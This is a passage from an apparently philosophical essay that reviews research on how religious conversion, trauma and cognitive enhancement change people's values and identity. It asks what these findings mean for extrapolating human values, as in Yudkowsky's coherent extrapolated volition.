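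Hui and colleagues also tested ten values without reporting any correction for the number of tests. Chance alone would produce a significant result in about one test in twenty, so it is unlikely to explain all five of the significant results they found. But if we divide the usual 5 per cent threshold by ten, the simplest correction, only the result for tradition remains significant.

Tradition was also one of the values the survey measured worst. Its reliability, which would be 1 if the questions about it agreed perfectly with one another, was 0.35. This doesn't refute the result, because random noise usually hides changes rather than creating them, but it means the questions hardly measure one common thing, and answers to one or two of them may have produced the whole rise. Schwartz's definition of tradition also includes accepting the customs and ideas of one's religion. Someone who has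 just acquired a religion has more of these to accept, and could score higher without becoming fonder of old customs in general.

Hui and colleagues measured values only at the start and end of their study, so a convert's values may have changed before the conversion, after it, or both. They think converting probably caused the changes, but someone might have joined a church because they had already started to care more about other people.

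### Whether belonging to a religion keeps changing people

Chan, Lau and colleagues used a larger sample from the same project in *Causal relationship between religiosity and value priorities*. Among 3,248 people, Christians and non-believers differed on all ten values. The researchers surveyed 695 of them again about three years later. With earlier scores held constant, being a Christian predicted higher later scores for tradition and lower ones for self-direction, hedonism and security. It did not predict later scores for benevolence or achievement, two of the values that had changed among the converts.

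Chan and colleagues conclude that religion may alter the four values, but regression to the mean could also explain their results. Suppose that Christians typically score 5 for tradition and non-believers 4, and that one person from each group scores 4 in the first survey. Scores are partly noise, so the Christian's 4 is more likely than the non-believer's to be unusually low for that person. Her next score will probably be higher even if she hasn't changed. All four of Chan's results are in the same direction as the existing differences between the groups, as we would expect from regression to the mean. And in Hui's overlapping sample, tradition became slightly less important to the people who were Christians throughout.

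The same doubt applies to *How Do Religious Identities and Basic Value Orientations Affect Each Other* (Sibley and Bulbulia, 2014), which followed 1,571 religious New Zealanders for a year. Those who identified strongly with their religion moved towards tradition, and those who identified weakly moved away from it. Sibley and Bulbulia also found that people who cared less about openness came to identify more strongly with their religion. Values may therefore help predict who becomes more committed to a religion, even if they do little to predict who will join one.

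### Converts in other countries

Bleidorn, Lenhausen and colleagues (2024), in *Psychological change before and after religious conversion and deconversion*, studied far more converts and could see when they changed. Of the roughly 20,000 adults in their Dutch panel, surveyed in eleven waves, 181 became Christians and 450 left Christianity. Converts went to more services and prayed more as their conversion approached, but their belief in God did not increase. At the time of conversion they became slightly less emotionally stable, extraverted and agreeable, which the researchers had not expected. Well-being did not change in either group. Bleidorn and colleagues conclude that psychological changes are generally small and mostly concern religious belief and practice. They did not measure Schwartz's values, so their results don't contradict the rise in benevolence that Hui found.

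Stronge, Bulbulia and colleagues (2020), in *Religion and the Development of Character*, also studied personality before and after conversion in New Zealand. But personality is weak evidence about values, since a person can come to think that helping others matters more and remain just as irritable.

A nine-year panel study in New Zealand used a measure closer to values, authoritarianism, which is roughly a readiness to obey established authorities and punish people who break conventions. Among 536 people who became Christians, authoritarianism was stable before conversion and rose slightly afterwards. Their support for hierarchy among social groups did not change. The timing suggests that conversion contributed to the rise, since the converts had not already been becoming more authoritarian.

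Political loyalties seem to be more stable. *Is Becoming Born-Again a Transformative Experience?* (Burge, 2021) used three American panel surveys, in which about one respondent in ten started or stopped describing themselves as a born-again Christian. Few of those who did changed their party allegiance, though more changed how often they attended church.

### The long approach to leaving

People who leave a religion often start to change well before they go. In *Psychological changes during faith exit*, Hui, Cheung and colleagues (2018) followed 632 Chinese Protestants, 188 of whom left the faith within three years. Before leaving, this group already had values and beliefs more like those of non-believers in other studies. Afterwards, their values changed much as the stayers' did, except that stimulation became more important to them. The researchers suspect that the other changes had happened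 long before.

In New Zealand, the 696 people who left Christianity during the nine-year panel also became less authoritarian both before and after leaving. In the Dutch panel, leavers lost religious beliefs and gave up religious practices before, during and after their departure.

*Characteristics, Predictors and Outcomes of Religious Deconversion* (Chen and Streib, 2026) uses repeated measurements of 502 Germans and Americans, taken about eight years before and eight years after some of them left the religion they grew up in. Those who left had been less religious from the start than those who stayed, and less inclined to accept their religion's texts and teachings as true. They were also more open to experience and had poorer relationships with other people. After leaving, they enjoyed thinking hard more than those who stayed.

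Leaving therefore looks more predictable than converting. Sample size may explain some of the difference, because a pattern is easier to find among 188 leavers than among 46 converts. But the same difference appeared for authoritarianism in New Zealand, where the two groups were closer in size. Church members also have years to grow dissatisfied with their church, whereas people who have never belonged to one may give no sign of how they would respond.

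### What people keep after leaving

*The values of religious nones, dones, and sacralized Americans* (Schwadel, Hardy and colleagues, 2021) found that many people who give up religious beliefs seem to keep religious values, which would be unexpected if the values depended on the beliefs. The study used a survey that followed young Americans from adolescence into their mid-to-late twenties. Compared with people who had never had a religion, those who had left one were closer to religious people in how much they valued security, conformity and tradition.

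*Faith still shapes morals and values*, the team's article in The Conversation, describes the pattern as a staircase, with religious people at the top, former believers in the middle and the never religious at the bottom. The pattern was clearest among former evangelical Protestants. It did not hold reliably for benevolence, on which former believers and the never religious did not differ significantly. According to *‘Residue effect’* (Gayman, 2021), a report from Schwadel's university, former believers cared more than the never religious about self-direction, pleasure and achievement, perhaps because they were enjoying freedoms that their religion had restricted.

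The idea of a "religious residue" comes from *Religious residue* (Van Tongeren, DeWall and colleagues, 2021), which found that former believers in the United States, the Netherlands, Hong Kong and New Zealand differed from both current believers and people who had never believed. In New Zealand, former believers were still relatively likely to help others, for example by volunteering. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, objects that participants in two of the studies had to state their religious identity before answering questions about helping others, which may have reminded former believers of their old ideals.

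The staircase comes from comparing different people, so it doesn't directly show that anyone kept a value. Hui's leavers already differed from other believers before they left, and Schwadel's may have been in the middle all along. Even so, they were more traditional than people who had grown up without religion, presumably because of something in their past. That may have been the religion itself, or churchgoing parents who also happened to be strict.

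The residue may fade with time. *Religious Identity and Morality* (2021), a related study of moral concerns such as loyalty and purity, found signs that it does. An earlier version of the Bielefeld paper, by Chen and Streib, reported that a trend towards religious irrelevance appeared to overturn the signs of residue in their data, although the published summary omits this. PsyPost's *Study finds a shift toward liberal politics after leaving religion* describes research in which young people who had left a religion had much the same political views as those who had never had one, with no sign that the religion's influence faded gradually. People may revise their political opinions sooner than their feelings about security or tradition.

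### Why the studies disagree

The teams counted different events as conversions. Hui counted people as converts if they switched from ticking another box to ticking "Christianity". *Longitudinal study of religious and spiritual transformation in adolescents attending Young Life* (2014) asked teenagers at a Christian summer camp whether they had undergone a transformation there, and 33 per cent said they had. Many of them may have been Christians already. *The Experience of Deconversion Among Polish Catholic Adolescents* treats leaving as a matter of degree and measures it with 27 statements about doubts, emptiness and withdrawal from the Church, so a teenager can score highly while still officially being Catholic.

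Culture probably matters too. Most Chinese Christians did not grow up in the faith, and *Psychological Predictors of Chinese Christians' Church Attendance and Religious Steadfastness* describes a clear point or period when most of them gave up an earlier outlook. In a country with a long Christian history, someone who joins a church may be returning to something familiar, which could explain why the Dutch converts' belief in God did not rise. Culture could also explain why Hui's converts moved away from conformity, if joining a church in Hong Kong takes more independence than it does elsewhere.

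The studies also measured different things, and nobody seems to have closely followed a large number of converts using a good measure of basic values. The best evidence that conversion itself changes these values therefore comes from the 46 people in Hui's sample.

### Predicting a conversion

An extrapolation of somebody's values might have to allow for religious conversion. About one in ten of the non-Christians in Hui's study converted within three years, though this rate is probably higher than in the general population because the researchers recruited partly through churches. Suppose a procedure extrapolates a non-believer's values over another twenty years of reflection. The person might become religious and care more about tradition, or might not. If the procedure can't determine from the person's present values which is more likely, the extrapolated wish has some of what Yudkowsky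 calls spread.

However, a questionnaire about ten broad values is a crude measure, and a procedure with a complete readout of somebody's brain might predict religious change much better. Even an ordinary observer in the Netherlands could have noticed that some people had started going to church. Still, Hui's result suggests that a person's stated priorities aren't enough to predict their religious future.

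The procedure might not need to make the prediction. Hui's one strong predictor was a belief about religious truth, and if people convert because they accept a religion's claims, the procedure could check whether those claims are true. CEV's clause "knew more" would then remove any conversion that rested on a mistake. But this would not cover people who join for the company or the way of life, as some of the Dutch converts may have done, since they began attending and praying more without believing more. Yudkowsky wants the extrapolation to include other people, but facts about God would not determine which people to imagine. Someone who spent twenty imagined years among kind and devout neighbours might end up with different values from someone who spent them among kind atheists.

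### Values that outlast their reasons

A woman might say that she respects tradition because God commands it. If God does not exist, someone extrapolating her values might infer that she would stop caring about tradition once she knew this. Schwadel's results suggest that this inference is unreliable, since people who have given up a religion often remain more traditional than those who never had one. Her belief may have led her to value tradition, but she may not need the belief to keep valuing it. Or she may have learned the value from her parents and cited God because people around her gave that reason.

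The procedure would then need a way to determine whether her remaining respect for tradition was really hers. Learning it through religion doesn't settle the question, since people learn most of their values from somebody. After thinking it through, she might discard it as a leftover from her faith, or she might decide that she still wanted it without God. If it does fade over the years, the answer also depends on how long the extrapolation runs. Stopping soon after the loss of faith would give a more traditional woman than continuing for decades, and the change in between might come from better reasoning or just from spending less time with churchgoers.

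This also makes it less likely that better information would bring people's values together, which CEV requires wherever it acts. A former evangelical and someone raised without religion may agree on every fact about God and still differ over how much tradition matters. Further discussion might narrow the gap, but correcting their factual errors would not be enough, because they already agree on the facts about God.

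## Trauma and whether people's accounts of their own change can be trusted

People usually choose to have a child or join a religion, so those who later approve of how it changed them tend to have consented beforehand. Trauma changes people without their consent, yet they may still approve of the change later. Suppose a system predicts that Mara will be badly hurt in a car crash, spend a year recovering, and say afterwards that the crash made her a kinder person and that she wouldn't undo it. If later endorsement were enough to justify an outcome, the system would have a reason to let the crash happen.

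Almost everyone would reject that, partly for reasons unrelated to endorsement. Mara might die, and a weighted sum of her selves would include the ones who spent a year in pain. It is also doubtful that her later approval counts in favour of the crash. She might be wrong about how she had changed, a possibility psychologists have tested. Or she might be right, and reasonably glad of the crash, yet have had no reason to want it beforehand.

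### How psychologists ask about growth

In the 1990s, the psychologists Richard Tedeschi and Lawrence Calhoun noticed that people struggling with trauma often described welcome changes too. They called this posttraumatic growth, meaning improvement beyond how the person was before the trauma, not just recovery. Blackie and Hudson (2022), in *Trauma exposure and short-term volitional personality trait change*, write that people report closer relationships, more appreciation of life, stronger spiritual beliefs, a sense of personal strength, and openness to new possibilities. They cite a meta-analysis in which as many as 52 per cent of participants reported moderate or high growth.

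According to Tedeschi and Calhoun's theory, summarised in *Understanding Posttraumatic Growth Following Lifetime Trauma*, a traumatic event shatters a person's core beliefs. The person tries to make sense of what happened, then learns to cope with intrusive thoughts, and finally rebuilds their beliefs through deliberate reflection. If the theory is right, trauma can transform people in much the way Paul describes.

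Researchers usually measure growth after trauma with the Posttraumatic Growth Inventory, a list of 21 statements such as "I have more compassion for others". People rate how much of each change they experienced as a result of their crisis, from 0 for no such change to 5 for a very great one. To answer accurately, a survivor would have to remember how compassionate she used to be, compare that with how compassionate she is now, and work out how much of the difference the crisis caused. The statements describe improvements, so someone who has become less compassionate can only answer 0.

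### Students measured before the trauma

The obvious way to check accounts of personal change is to measure people before and after a trauma. But researchers seldom know in advance who will suffer one, and Levin, Shmulewitz and colleagues note in *Longitudinal PTSD trajectories before and after the October 7, 2023, terror attacks* that earlier measurements are rarely available. One solution is to survey many students, then survey them again after some have suffered a trauma.

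Frazier, Tennen and colleagues (2009), in *Does self-reported posttraumatic growth reflect genuine positive change?*, surveyed students twice, two months apart, and 122 of them reported a traumatic event in between. In both surveys, students described their current lives in the areas where people usually report growth. In the second, those 122 also completed the Posttraumatic Growth Inventory. Their inventory scores were mostly unrelated to the change between their two descriptions. Students who reported more growth on the inventory had become more distressed since the first survey, whereas those whose descriptions showed growth had become less distressed.

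Boals, Bedford and Callahan (2019), in *Perceptions of Change after a Trauma and Perceived Posttraumatic Growth*, repeated the study over a semester with 64 students who had experienced a trauma. They used a version of the inventory that asks about the past two weeks, so a student rates how much compassion she has now rather than how much she has gained. In the earlier study, change in this measure correlated at 0.22 with reported growth, so each accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in the other. Boals and his colleagues found a correlation of −0.22, too weak to distinguish from zero in a group that size. The students' scores for their current lives fell slightly on average, yet most of them presumably reported some growth, since their average score for reported growth was about 38.

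Reported growth may partly be a way of coping. Students who tended to cope by avoidance before the trauma, for example by refusing to believe that something had happened, later reported more growth. Their greater distress doesn't show that believing in growth is harmful. As Boals and colleagues point out, the belief may relieve only some of the distress, and the people who were hurt most may have the greatest need for it.

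At the end of the semester, the students also rated how they had been at the start. The change from this remembered rating to their current one had a correlation of 0.67 with their measured change. This is weaker evidence that they judged their own change well than it seems, because the remembered and measured changes both use the same end-of-semester rating and would be correlated even if the students remembered badly. Among all the students who completed the study, with or without a trauma, the correlation was 0.57. The published figures imply that it would have been roughly 0.3 if the students' memories had held no information about the start of the semester beyond what their current ratings gave.

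So the students did remember something, but their remembered ratings correlated only 0.59 with the ratings they had given about three months earlier. Pettigrew's method for putting two selves on one scale requires a parent to remember how strongly she used to prefer one life to another, perhaps many years ago. These results suggest that she would remember this only roughly.

### The case for real growth

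People who believe in posttraumatic growth can object that these studies ended too soon. *Posttraumatic Growth as a Pathway to Wellness for Individuals and Organizations*, a recent statement of their position, attributes survivors' new confidence to the work of rebuilding their core beliefs, which could take years. Calhoun and Tedeschi also hold that only "seismic" events, which shake those beliefs, produce growth. The students' traumas included road accidents and natural disasters, and some of these may not have shaken their core beliefs. Boals and colleagues accept both limitations, and mention one study that they consider an important exception to the usual result. However, that study was about starting high school, which isn't traumatic for most people.

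A defender could also argue that trauma changes the standard people use. After a bereavement, a man might realise how shallow his friendships had been. He might rate them 4 out of 5 both before and after, even though they had become closer, because he now expects more. This is a good objection to comparing ratings made at different times. But it doesn't apply to the students' ratings of then and now, since they made both at the end of the semester, presumably by the same standard. Those ratings didn't match the inventory either.

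Believing you have grown might also help you grow later. *Does Perceived Posttraumatic Growth Predict Observed Changes* (Gangel, Kemmerly and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 804 midlife adults who had each experienced a major negative event in the past year. The participants completed three surveys over six months and reported twice a day for three weeks on how they were behaving and feeling, which produced 32,099 reports. Perceived growth did not predict later growth in either the surveys or the twice-daily reports. The study began after the events, so it can't show whether the participants were right about how they had already changed.

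Averages might also hide a minority who really grow. *Individual and experiential predictors of character development across the deployment cycle* (Chopik, Kelley and colleagues, 2021) looked for such a group among 179,026 American soldiers on their first deployment. The soldiers rated their own character strengths, such as warmth and self-control, once before leaving and up to three times after returning. The researchers found one group whose strengths stayed high and another whose strengths stayed lower, but none whose strengths grew. In the team's previous study, 63 per cent of soldiers hardly changed, and the rest declined and had not fully recovered two years later. Many deployments involve no trauma, so these findings are weaker evidence about trauma survivors.

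Blackie and Hudson compared 146 British people who had experienced a trauma in the past month with 146 others of the same age and sex who had not. They measured personality every two weeks for sixteen weeks and found no pattern of improvement. Among people who had no wish to become more agreeable, those with a trauma became less agreeable than those without one. This study also started after the trauma, so it would have missed any change that happened immediately.

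The most encouraging result comes from *Character strengths before and after September 11* (2003), an online questionnaire study with 4,817 respondents. People who answered in the two months after the attacks scored higher on gratitude, hope, kindness, leadership, love, spirituality and teamwork than those who answered before the attacks. Scores were still higher ten months later. But the before and after groups were different people, and people who seek out a character questionnaire just after an attack may not be typical.

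*Guilt, shame, and fear in relation to posttraumatic growth through psychological flexibility* acknowledges that the dispute continues. The students' results make it hard to treat a survivor's report of growth as good evidence of it, at least in the first few months, though they don't rule out that some people grow.

### Values after war and terrorism

None of these studies measured Schwartz's values, but others have done so around the time of wars and attacks. Pop and David included wars in their meta-analysis, but they seem to have ignored the direction of change, so the individual studies are more informative.

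*Values Following a Major Terrorist Incident* (Verkasalo et al., 2006) compared Finnish students surveyed before September 11, 2001, with others surveyed afterwards. The day after the attacks, adolescents rated security as more important than a matched group had before. In two later groups, the ratings fell back towards the earlier level. University students showed a similar rise and fall. The study compared matched groups and did not follow the same people, but the pattern suggests the attacks alarmed young people in a distant country without changing their values for long.

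War at home seems to have had a larger, or at least longer, effect. *Value changes during war* (Mizrahi, Roziner and Tartakovsky, 2025) surveyed 600 Jewish Israelis aged 18 to 35 a few weeks before Hamas's attack of October 2023. Eight months later, during the war in Gaza, the same people cared more about the security of society and having power over others, and less about achievement and acting independently. Those who felt in greater personal danger moved further towards power and away from concern for the welfare of people in general. *Exploring shifts in values among urban Senegalese* describes similar changes among young Israelis during the 2006 Lebanon war, when security, power and tradition became more important to them, and self-direction and benevolence less so.

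Both Israeli results concern people still at war, so they don't show whether the changes last. *Shared dysphoric experiences activate identity fusion, but not forever*, a survey of 1,479 Ukrainians, found that people's sense of being one with their country and with democracy was stronger at the start of the war and weaker again once it had become chronic. This survey too used different people each time.

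The values of soldiers deployed abroad changed less than those of Israeli civilians, perhaps because soldiers choose their profession and train for danger. The values of 320 Swedish soldiers stayed largely stable over six months in Afghanistan, though soldiers who saw more combat changed slightly more. Another study found no significant change in the average values of 91 German soldiers, most of them in the medical service, who were deployed to Kosovo, Afghanistan or Mali.

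Whether a change counts as growth can also depend on who judges it. *Does Deployment to War Affect Public Service Motivation?* followed two companies of soldiers who served in Afghanistan in 2011. Their compassion fell and their commitment to the public interest rose. A soldier might be proud of this change even if his wife misses how compassionate he used to be. *Changing prosocial values following an existential threat* (2019) found that after a military operation in Israel, concern for humanity in general changed differently among people on the left and on the right, so each side might regard the other's change as a loss.

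For value extrapolation, it matters whether these people acquired new values or applied their old ones to a more dangerous world. An Israeli who wants more security while rockets are falling may want what she would always have wanted in that situation. If so, extrapolating what she would want in peacetime should give much the same result whether we start from her values before the war or during it. The Finnish students fit this explanation well. Someone who still distrusted strangers ten years after the war ended would fit it less well.

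### Being glad, and why that may not be a reason

Even if survivors described their own change perfectly, their approval might not be a reason to cause it. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Harman (2009) starts with a case where the reasoning in the title works. She is deciding whether to work on a paper or see a film, realises that she will be glad tomorrow if she works, and concludes that she should work. The same reasoning fails for a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby. She can correctly predict that she will love the child and be glad she had it, but she should still wait until she is older.

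The two cases seem to rely on the same principle, which Harman calls Reflection for Desires. It holds that you should prefer something now if you reasonably expect to prefer it in the future, that future preference will be reasonable, and you will be no worse placed to judge then than you are now. A similar principle is plausible for beliefs. If you knew that you would believe something tomorrow on better evidence, you might as well believe it today, because beliefs always aim at the truth, which doesn't change between today and tomorrow.

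Harman argues that preferences are different because they can reasonably depend on whom we love. The young mother may admit that her life would have gone better if she had waited, and still reasonably prefer the world with her daughter in it. But before she conceives there is no daughter to love, so the same preference would be unreasonable. Harman says the same about a terrible experience that teaches a person a great deal. Afterwards you may reasonably prefer that it happened, because it made you who you are, but wanting it beforehand can still be unreasonable.

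Suppose Mara meets her future husband in the hospital after her crash. She would be glad of the crash for the rest of her life, and nobody would call her irrational, but her gladness wouldn't be a reason for anyone to seek out a crash.

According to Harman, we are usually glad of a choice because it was the better one, so expecting to be glad is some evidence that we should make it. The evidence fails if the gladness would be unreasonable or based on misleading information. It also fails if the gladness would come from love for a particular person, or from being unable to identify with the person we would otherwise have become.

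Harman argues that even if the fourteen-year-old would be glad whichever choice she made, the two predictions don't cancel out. If they did, both choices would be reasonable, and in Harman's view having the baby at fourteen isn't. Comparing how glad she would be after each choice doesn't help either. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and can barely support them. A fifth would make the whole family worse off, but Mary would love the child and find the thought of its absence unbearable. If she didn't have it, she would feel only mild satisfaction at having been prudent. A procedure that selected whatever its user would be most glad of would select having the fifth child.

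Relying on approval seems safer when someone would be glad to have done something and would also regret not doing it. Harman finds no clear counterexample, but leaves open whether some aversions could make people reasonably regret the better choice. The rule wouldn't help Mara anyway, because she would probably approve of either life.

Harman's argument works best where people agree on which option is better. Most of us think that a girl of fourteen should wait to have a child, and can see that being glad later that she didn't wait wouldn't change this. Nobody has a comparable standard for judging Mara's choice at 35. The argument shows that her future love for a child doesn't settle whether she should have one, but it doesn't show that she should stay childless.

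### Preferences adapted to circumstances

Philosophers call a preference adaptive if a person has come to think a worse option better because they can't escape it. The usual comparison is with the fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Trauma seems likely to produce such preferences because nobody can undo it, and having a child is almost as hard to undo.

Harman thinks adaptation and attachment are different problems. Many deaf adults are glad that nobody cured their deafness when they were babies. Some people explain this as an adaptive preference, which the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes criticises them for doing. Harman also denies that these adults are making a mistake, since deafness has shaped their characters and it is reasonable to value the person one has become. But she argues that their gladness doesn't show that deafness is as good as hearing, or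 that parents should refuse treatment for a deaf baby. Her own view that deafness is considerably worse than hearing is controversial, but this argument doesn't depend on it.

A survivor's approval can therefore mislead in two ways. She may have talked herself into believing that the crash improved her, which careful questioning might reveal. Or she may see her life clearly and love what came of it, in which case there is no mistake to find.

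Adapting to circumstances isn't always self-deception, either. If Mara lost the use of her hands in the crash and took up singing, she might come to love it more than she had ever loved the piano. That would be a sensible way to live, and her pleasure would be real. She would be deceiving herself only if she insisted that the piano had never given her much, a claim that a record from before the crash could disprove.

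### What a procedure could learn from approval

Later approval is most informative when the later self knows more but judges by the same values. When Harman is glad she worked on her paper, she is judging by the standards she had the night before. Checking whether Mara is also judging by her earlier values requires a record of what she valued before the change, because her memory is a poor source. A procedure that began with a full readout of her mind would have that record, which psychologists usually get only by luck, as the team in Israel did.

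Suppose Mara has a child, and at 40 she is glad she did and says that motherhood has made her much warmer. If the record shows that she was just as warm at 35 and cared about the same things, she is wrong about how she changed. But she then seems more likely to be judging by her old standards, with better information, so the procedure could give her approval more weight. If the record shows that her values changed a great deal, her approval may simply express the new ones, and we can't tell from the record whether those should count.

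The procedure would also need to allow for ordinary drift in her values and to wait long enough for temporary changes to fade. A Finnish teenager interviewed the day after the September 11 attacks might have approved of a much more cautious life than he would have wanted a few months later.

No earlier record could include Mara's love for her child, since the child didn't exist. The procedure would therefore need a question for her later self other than whether she was glad. The young mother in Harman's example can say that she is glad to have her daughter and also that she should have waited. Similarly, a procedure could include asking mothers whether they would advise a childless woman with their old values to do as they did. Their answers would still depend on how well they remembered those values and how far they could set aside their feelings for their own children.

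## Whether the enhanced person is still the same person

Mara would still be Mara after a car crash or the birth of a child, even if her values had changed. Enhancement alters the mind itself, and some philosophers think that a large enough enhancement would end one person's existence and begin another's. If they are right, Mara has no more reason to heed the enhanced woman's approval than a stranger's. Value extrapolation would have a problem too, because it relies on what people would want if they thought faster and better, and those wishes might be somebody else's.

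A procedure might need to preserve up to three things. The first is numerical identity, which makes a grown woman the same individual as the baby in an old photograph. The second is connectedness, which is how much of Mara's memory, aims and character the later woman keeps. After total amnesia, Mara would presumably be the same individual with few connections to her past, whereas a perfect copy of her would have all the connections but be a different individual. The third is recognition, meaning that present Mara would see herself in an accurate description of the later woman. She might not recognise herself in a later self who remembered everything but found research dull.

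Suppose Mara can choose between two enhancements. The modest one would let her learn and remember as well as the most gifted people alive. The radical one would keep adding to her mind for decades, until no unenhanced person could follow her thoughts.

### Whether Mara would survive

On the biological account of numerical identity, Mara exists for as long as the living human organism does. DeGrazia (2005), in *Enhancement Technologies and Human Identity*, favours this account, which implies that she would survive even in a permanent coma. A drug that improves her memory doesn't kill the organism, so she would survive the modest enhancement. It is less clear whether she would survive the radical enhancement if it eventually replaces her brain with electronics.

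On psychological accounts, an enhanced person is still the same person only if her mental life continues. Some accounts require particular connections, such as remembering an earlier experience or carrying out an earlier intention. Others require only that a basic capacity, such as consciousness, persists. DeGrazia argues that an enhanced person would normally meet either requirement, since she would remember her life before the treatment and keep most of her intentions and attitudes. The bioethicist Walter Glannon had suggested that altering the brain systems behind someone's mental life could alter their identity. DeGrazia replies that psychological accounts require the same mental life to continue but allow its abilities to change.

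The philosopher Susan Schneider (2008) is more doubtful about large alterations. In *Future Minds*, she examines a view common among advocates of radical enhancement, which she calls patternism. It holds that a person is essentially a pattern of memories and mental organisation, roughly the program that the brain runs. An old example from Thomas Reid raises a difficulty for this view. A general remembers capturing a flag as a young officer, and the officer remembered being flogged as a boy, but the general has forgotten the flogging. If memory makes someone the same person over time, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, but the general is not the boy, which is a contradiction.

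The usual fix is to require only an unbroken chain of overlapping connections, so the general is the same person as the boy because the officer links them. Schneider allows that gradual change might preserve a person in a similar way, but asks how abrupt a change can be before it breaks the pattern. Some cases are clear: erasing someone's childhood memories would break it, and routine repair of ageing cells would not. She finds it much harder to judge a memory chip for a law student or a new sense such as echolocation. In *The Future of the Mind*, she asks of someone who keeps adding chips, "At what point will you even be you?" The route to a radically enhanced mind may consist mostly of these harder cases.

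Schneider also has a more ambitious argument, based on two cases. In the first, a machine scans an astronaut's brain, destroys it, and builds an exact duplicate on another planet. If the machine had failed to destroy the original, the astronaut would still be on Earth and the duplicate would be someone else, so the duplicate must be someone else even when the original is destroyed. In the second, doctors replace a patient's neurons with artificial ones, 1 per cent at a time. The final patient consists of new material, like the duplicate, but it seems absurd that replacing any particular 1 per cent could have turned the patient into someone else. Schneider concludes that patternism is deeply flawed and that even mild enhancement might be fatal.

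The last step is weak because the lack of a sharp boundary doesn't make the first 1 per cent dangerous. No single lost hair makes a man bald, but some men are bald and others clearly aren't. Also, unlike the duplicate, the patient hasn't replaced anyone who could have gone on living elsewhere. Schneider's more modest point still holds, since nobody has a principled test for which large changes a person survives.

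Value extrapolation can partly avoid this difficulty because it doesn't enhance anybody. Its designers can stipulate that the cleverer woman they imagine is Mara, just as Mara does when she wonders what she would do if she won the lottery. But even with that stipulation, the imagined woman's wishes are informative about Mara's only if the two have enough in common.

### Connections that weaken by degrees

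Pettigrew took from Parfit the idea that connectedness matters more than identity. Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, explains Parfit's reasons by imagining an operation that replaces half of your brain with powerful circuits. Most people feel that the patient who wakes up must either be you or not be you. Parfit compared such questions to asking whether England was the same nation after 1066. He thought that once we know what changed and what stayed the same, there is nothing left to discover, and we only have to decide how much continuity to require.

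Parfit also argued from cases of branching. Suppose a computer could take over your mental life in a way that was as good as survival. If a second computer took it over too, the results couldn't both be you, because they would be two different people, and neither would have the better claim. So you would no longer exist. But the second computer wouldn't make the first version of you any worse off, so it would be strange to think of this as a kind of death. Parfit concluded that people should care about the psychological connections themselves, and care less as they weaken.

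Taking an enhancement slowly protects numerical identity much better than it protects connectedness. Suppose Mara takes the radical enhancement in yearly doses, and each dose breaks a tenth of her remaining connections to the Mara of today. About 35 per cent remain after ten doses, and about 12 per cent after twenty. Each year's Mara keeps most of her connections to the previous year's, so the chain is unbroken and she would survive on many psychological accounts of identity. But she would have little in common with the woman who took the first dose.

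Weir uses Parfit's view against people who hope to live on as greatly enhanced beings. They hope for this because they care a great deal about their own survival, which Weir thinks makes sense only if identity is a deep, all-or-nothing fact. But they expect to survive because they think identity is just a continuing pattern, and on that view survival matters much less. The philosopher Ernest Sosa would reply that someone who loves cubes, and learns that cubes are six-sided solids with square faces, should start to value such solids. Weir instead compares the case to someone who values amethyst for a supposed magical power to prevent drunkenness and then learns that it is ordinary violet quartz. The amethyst comparison is better if people value survival because they believe in something like a soul, but many people who don't believe in souls still want to be alive next year. Weir's argument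 is mainly about replacing the whole nervous system, which Mara's modest enhancement doesn't involve.

Parfit's view helps a procedure that weighs the wishes of different selves, because the procedure needn't decide whether the enhanced woman is Mara. It could give her wishes less weight as the connections weaken, as Pettigrew does. But its designers would have to decide which connections count. A better memory could make Mara at 80 more connected to her present life than an ordinary woman of 80 is to her own earlier life, even if Mara had given up every aim she has now. If memories and aims counted equally, the gain in memory could offset the loss of her aims.

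### Growing up or being taken over

Bostrom argues that people could become far more capable than any human alive and remain themselves, because they could grow cleverer and still keep their memories, goals and personality. He contrasts this with an ordinary man, Joe Bloggs, turning into the composer Joseph Haydn. Bloggs would have to lose all three, so becoming Haydn might not be good for him even if Haydn's life was better.

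Bostrom thinks the case that an enhanced person is still the same person is strongest if the change adds abilities without removing old ones, happens gradually, and consists of steps that the person freely and competently chooses. It also helps if the person can still use their old abilities, keeps their memories and many of their basic desires and relationships, and can fit the change into their life story. Bostrom doesn't require all of this, and thinks we should be no stricter about technology than about emigration or religious conversion. He mainly compares enhancement to growing up. An adult is vastly more capable than a baby, so any standard of identity strict enough to rule out radical enhancement would probably rule out growing up too. Yet we don't think it is bad for a child to grow up.

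This is a good reply to the claim that great change is always a kind of death, but it is less helpful to Mara, because a baby has no considered plans that growing up could overturn. A ten-year-old who loves her games and finds adults boring is closer to Mara's case, and she does lose something by growing up. We think the exchange is worthwhile, but we are adults judging by adult values, so our confidence is partly a case of later endorsement.

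The philosopher Nicholas Agar accepts modest enhancement but rejects radical enhancement. *The Objective and Anthropocentric Ideals of Enhancement* (2014), a blog article on his book, puts the boundary between them at the extremes of human experience. Mara's first enhancement would fall within that boundary, but her second would not. According to *Truly Human Enhancement*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Agar considers radical enhancement a transformative change and illustrates this with the 1956 film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*. In the film, aliens take over sleeping people, who wake with all their memories but identify completely with the aliens' values.

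The snatched people would pass a test based on memory and would presumably endorse what had happened to them, yet hardly anyone would agree to join them. So memory and later endorsement together don't guarantee that what people want to preserve has survived. Enhancement may not resemble the film, though. The aliens impose values unrelated to what their victims cared about, whereas a cleverer Mara might revise her values by thinking about the ones she already has.

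Bostrom could say that the snatched people fail his conditions, since they lose their basic desires overnight and without choosing to. So he and Agar disagree less about identity than about what radical enhancement would do to people's desires. Most of Bostrom's conditions concern how the change happens, but taking his pills gradually and by choice did not protect Gandhi. The requirement to keep one's basic desires would better protect someone like him, but it is the hardest to guarantee in advance.

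Agar's worry also applies to changes that don't affect Mara's moral values. If she loves research because she can share problems with her colleagues, she may lose this once their problems seem trivial to her. Bostrom replies to similar worries that people who learn to love difficult music can still enjoy folk songs, and that greater minds would find greater challenges. He also imagines a society of equally enhanced people, who would have each other for company. But someone attached to her old colleagues and problems may not regard new ones as replacements. Bostrom accepts that becoming vastly more capable could be bad for a man whose deepest commitment is to a wife who doesn't want him to do it.

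### A change that belongs to one's own story

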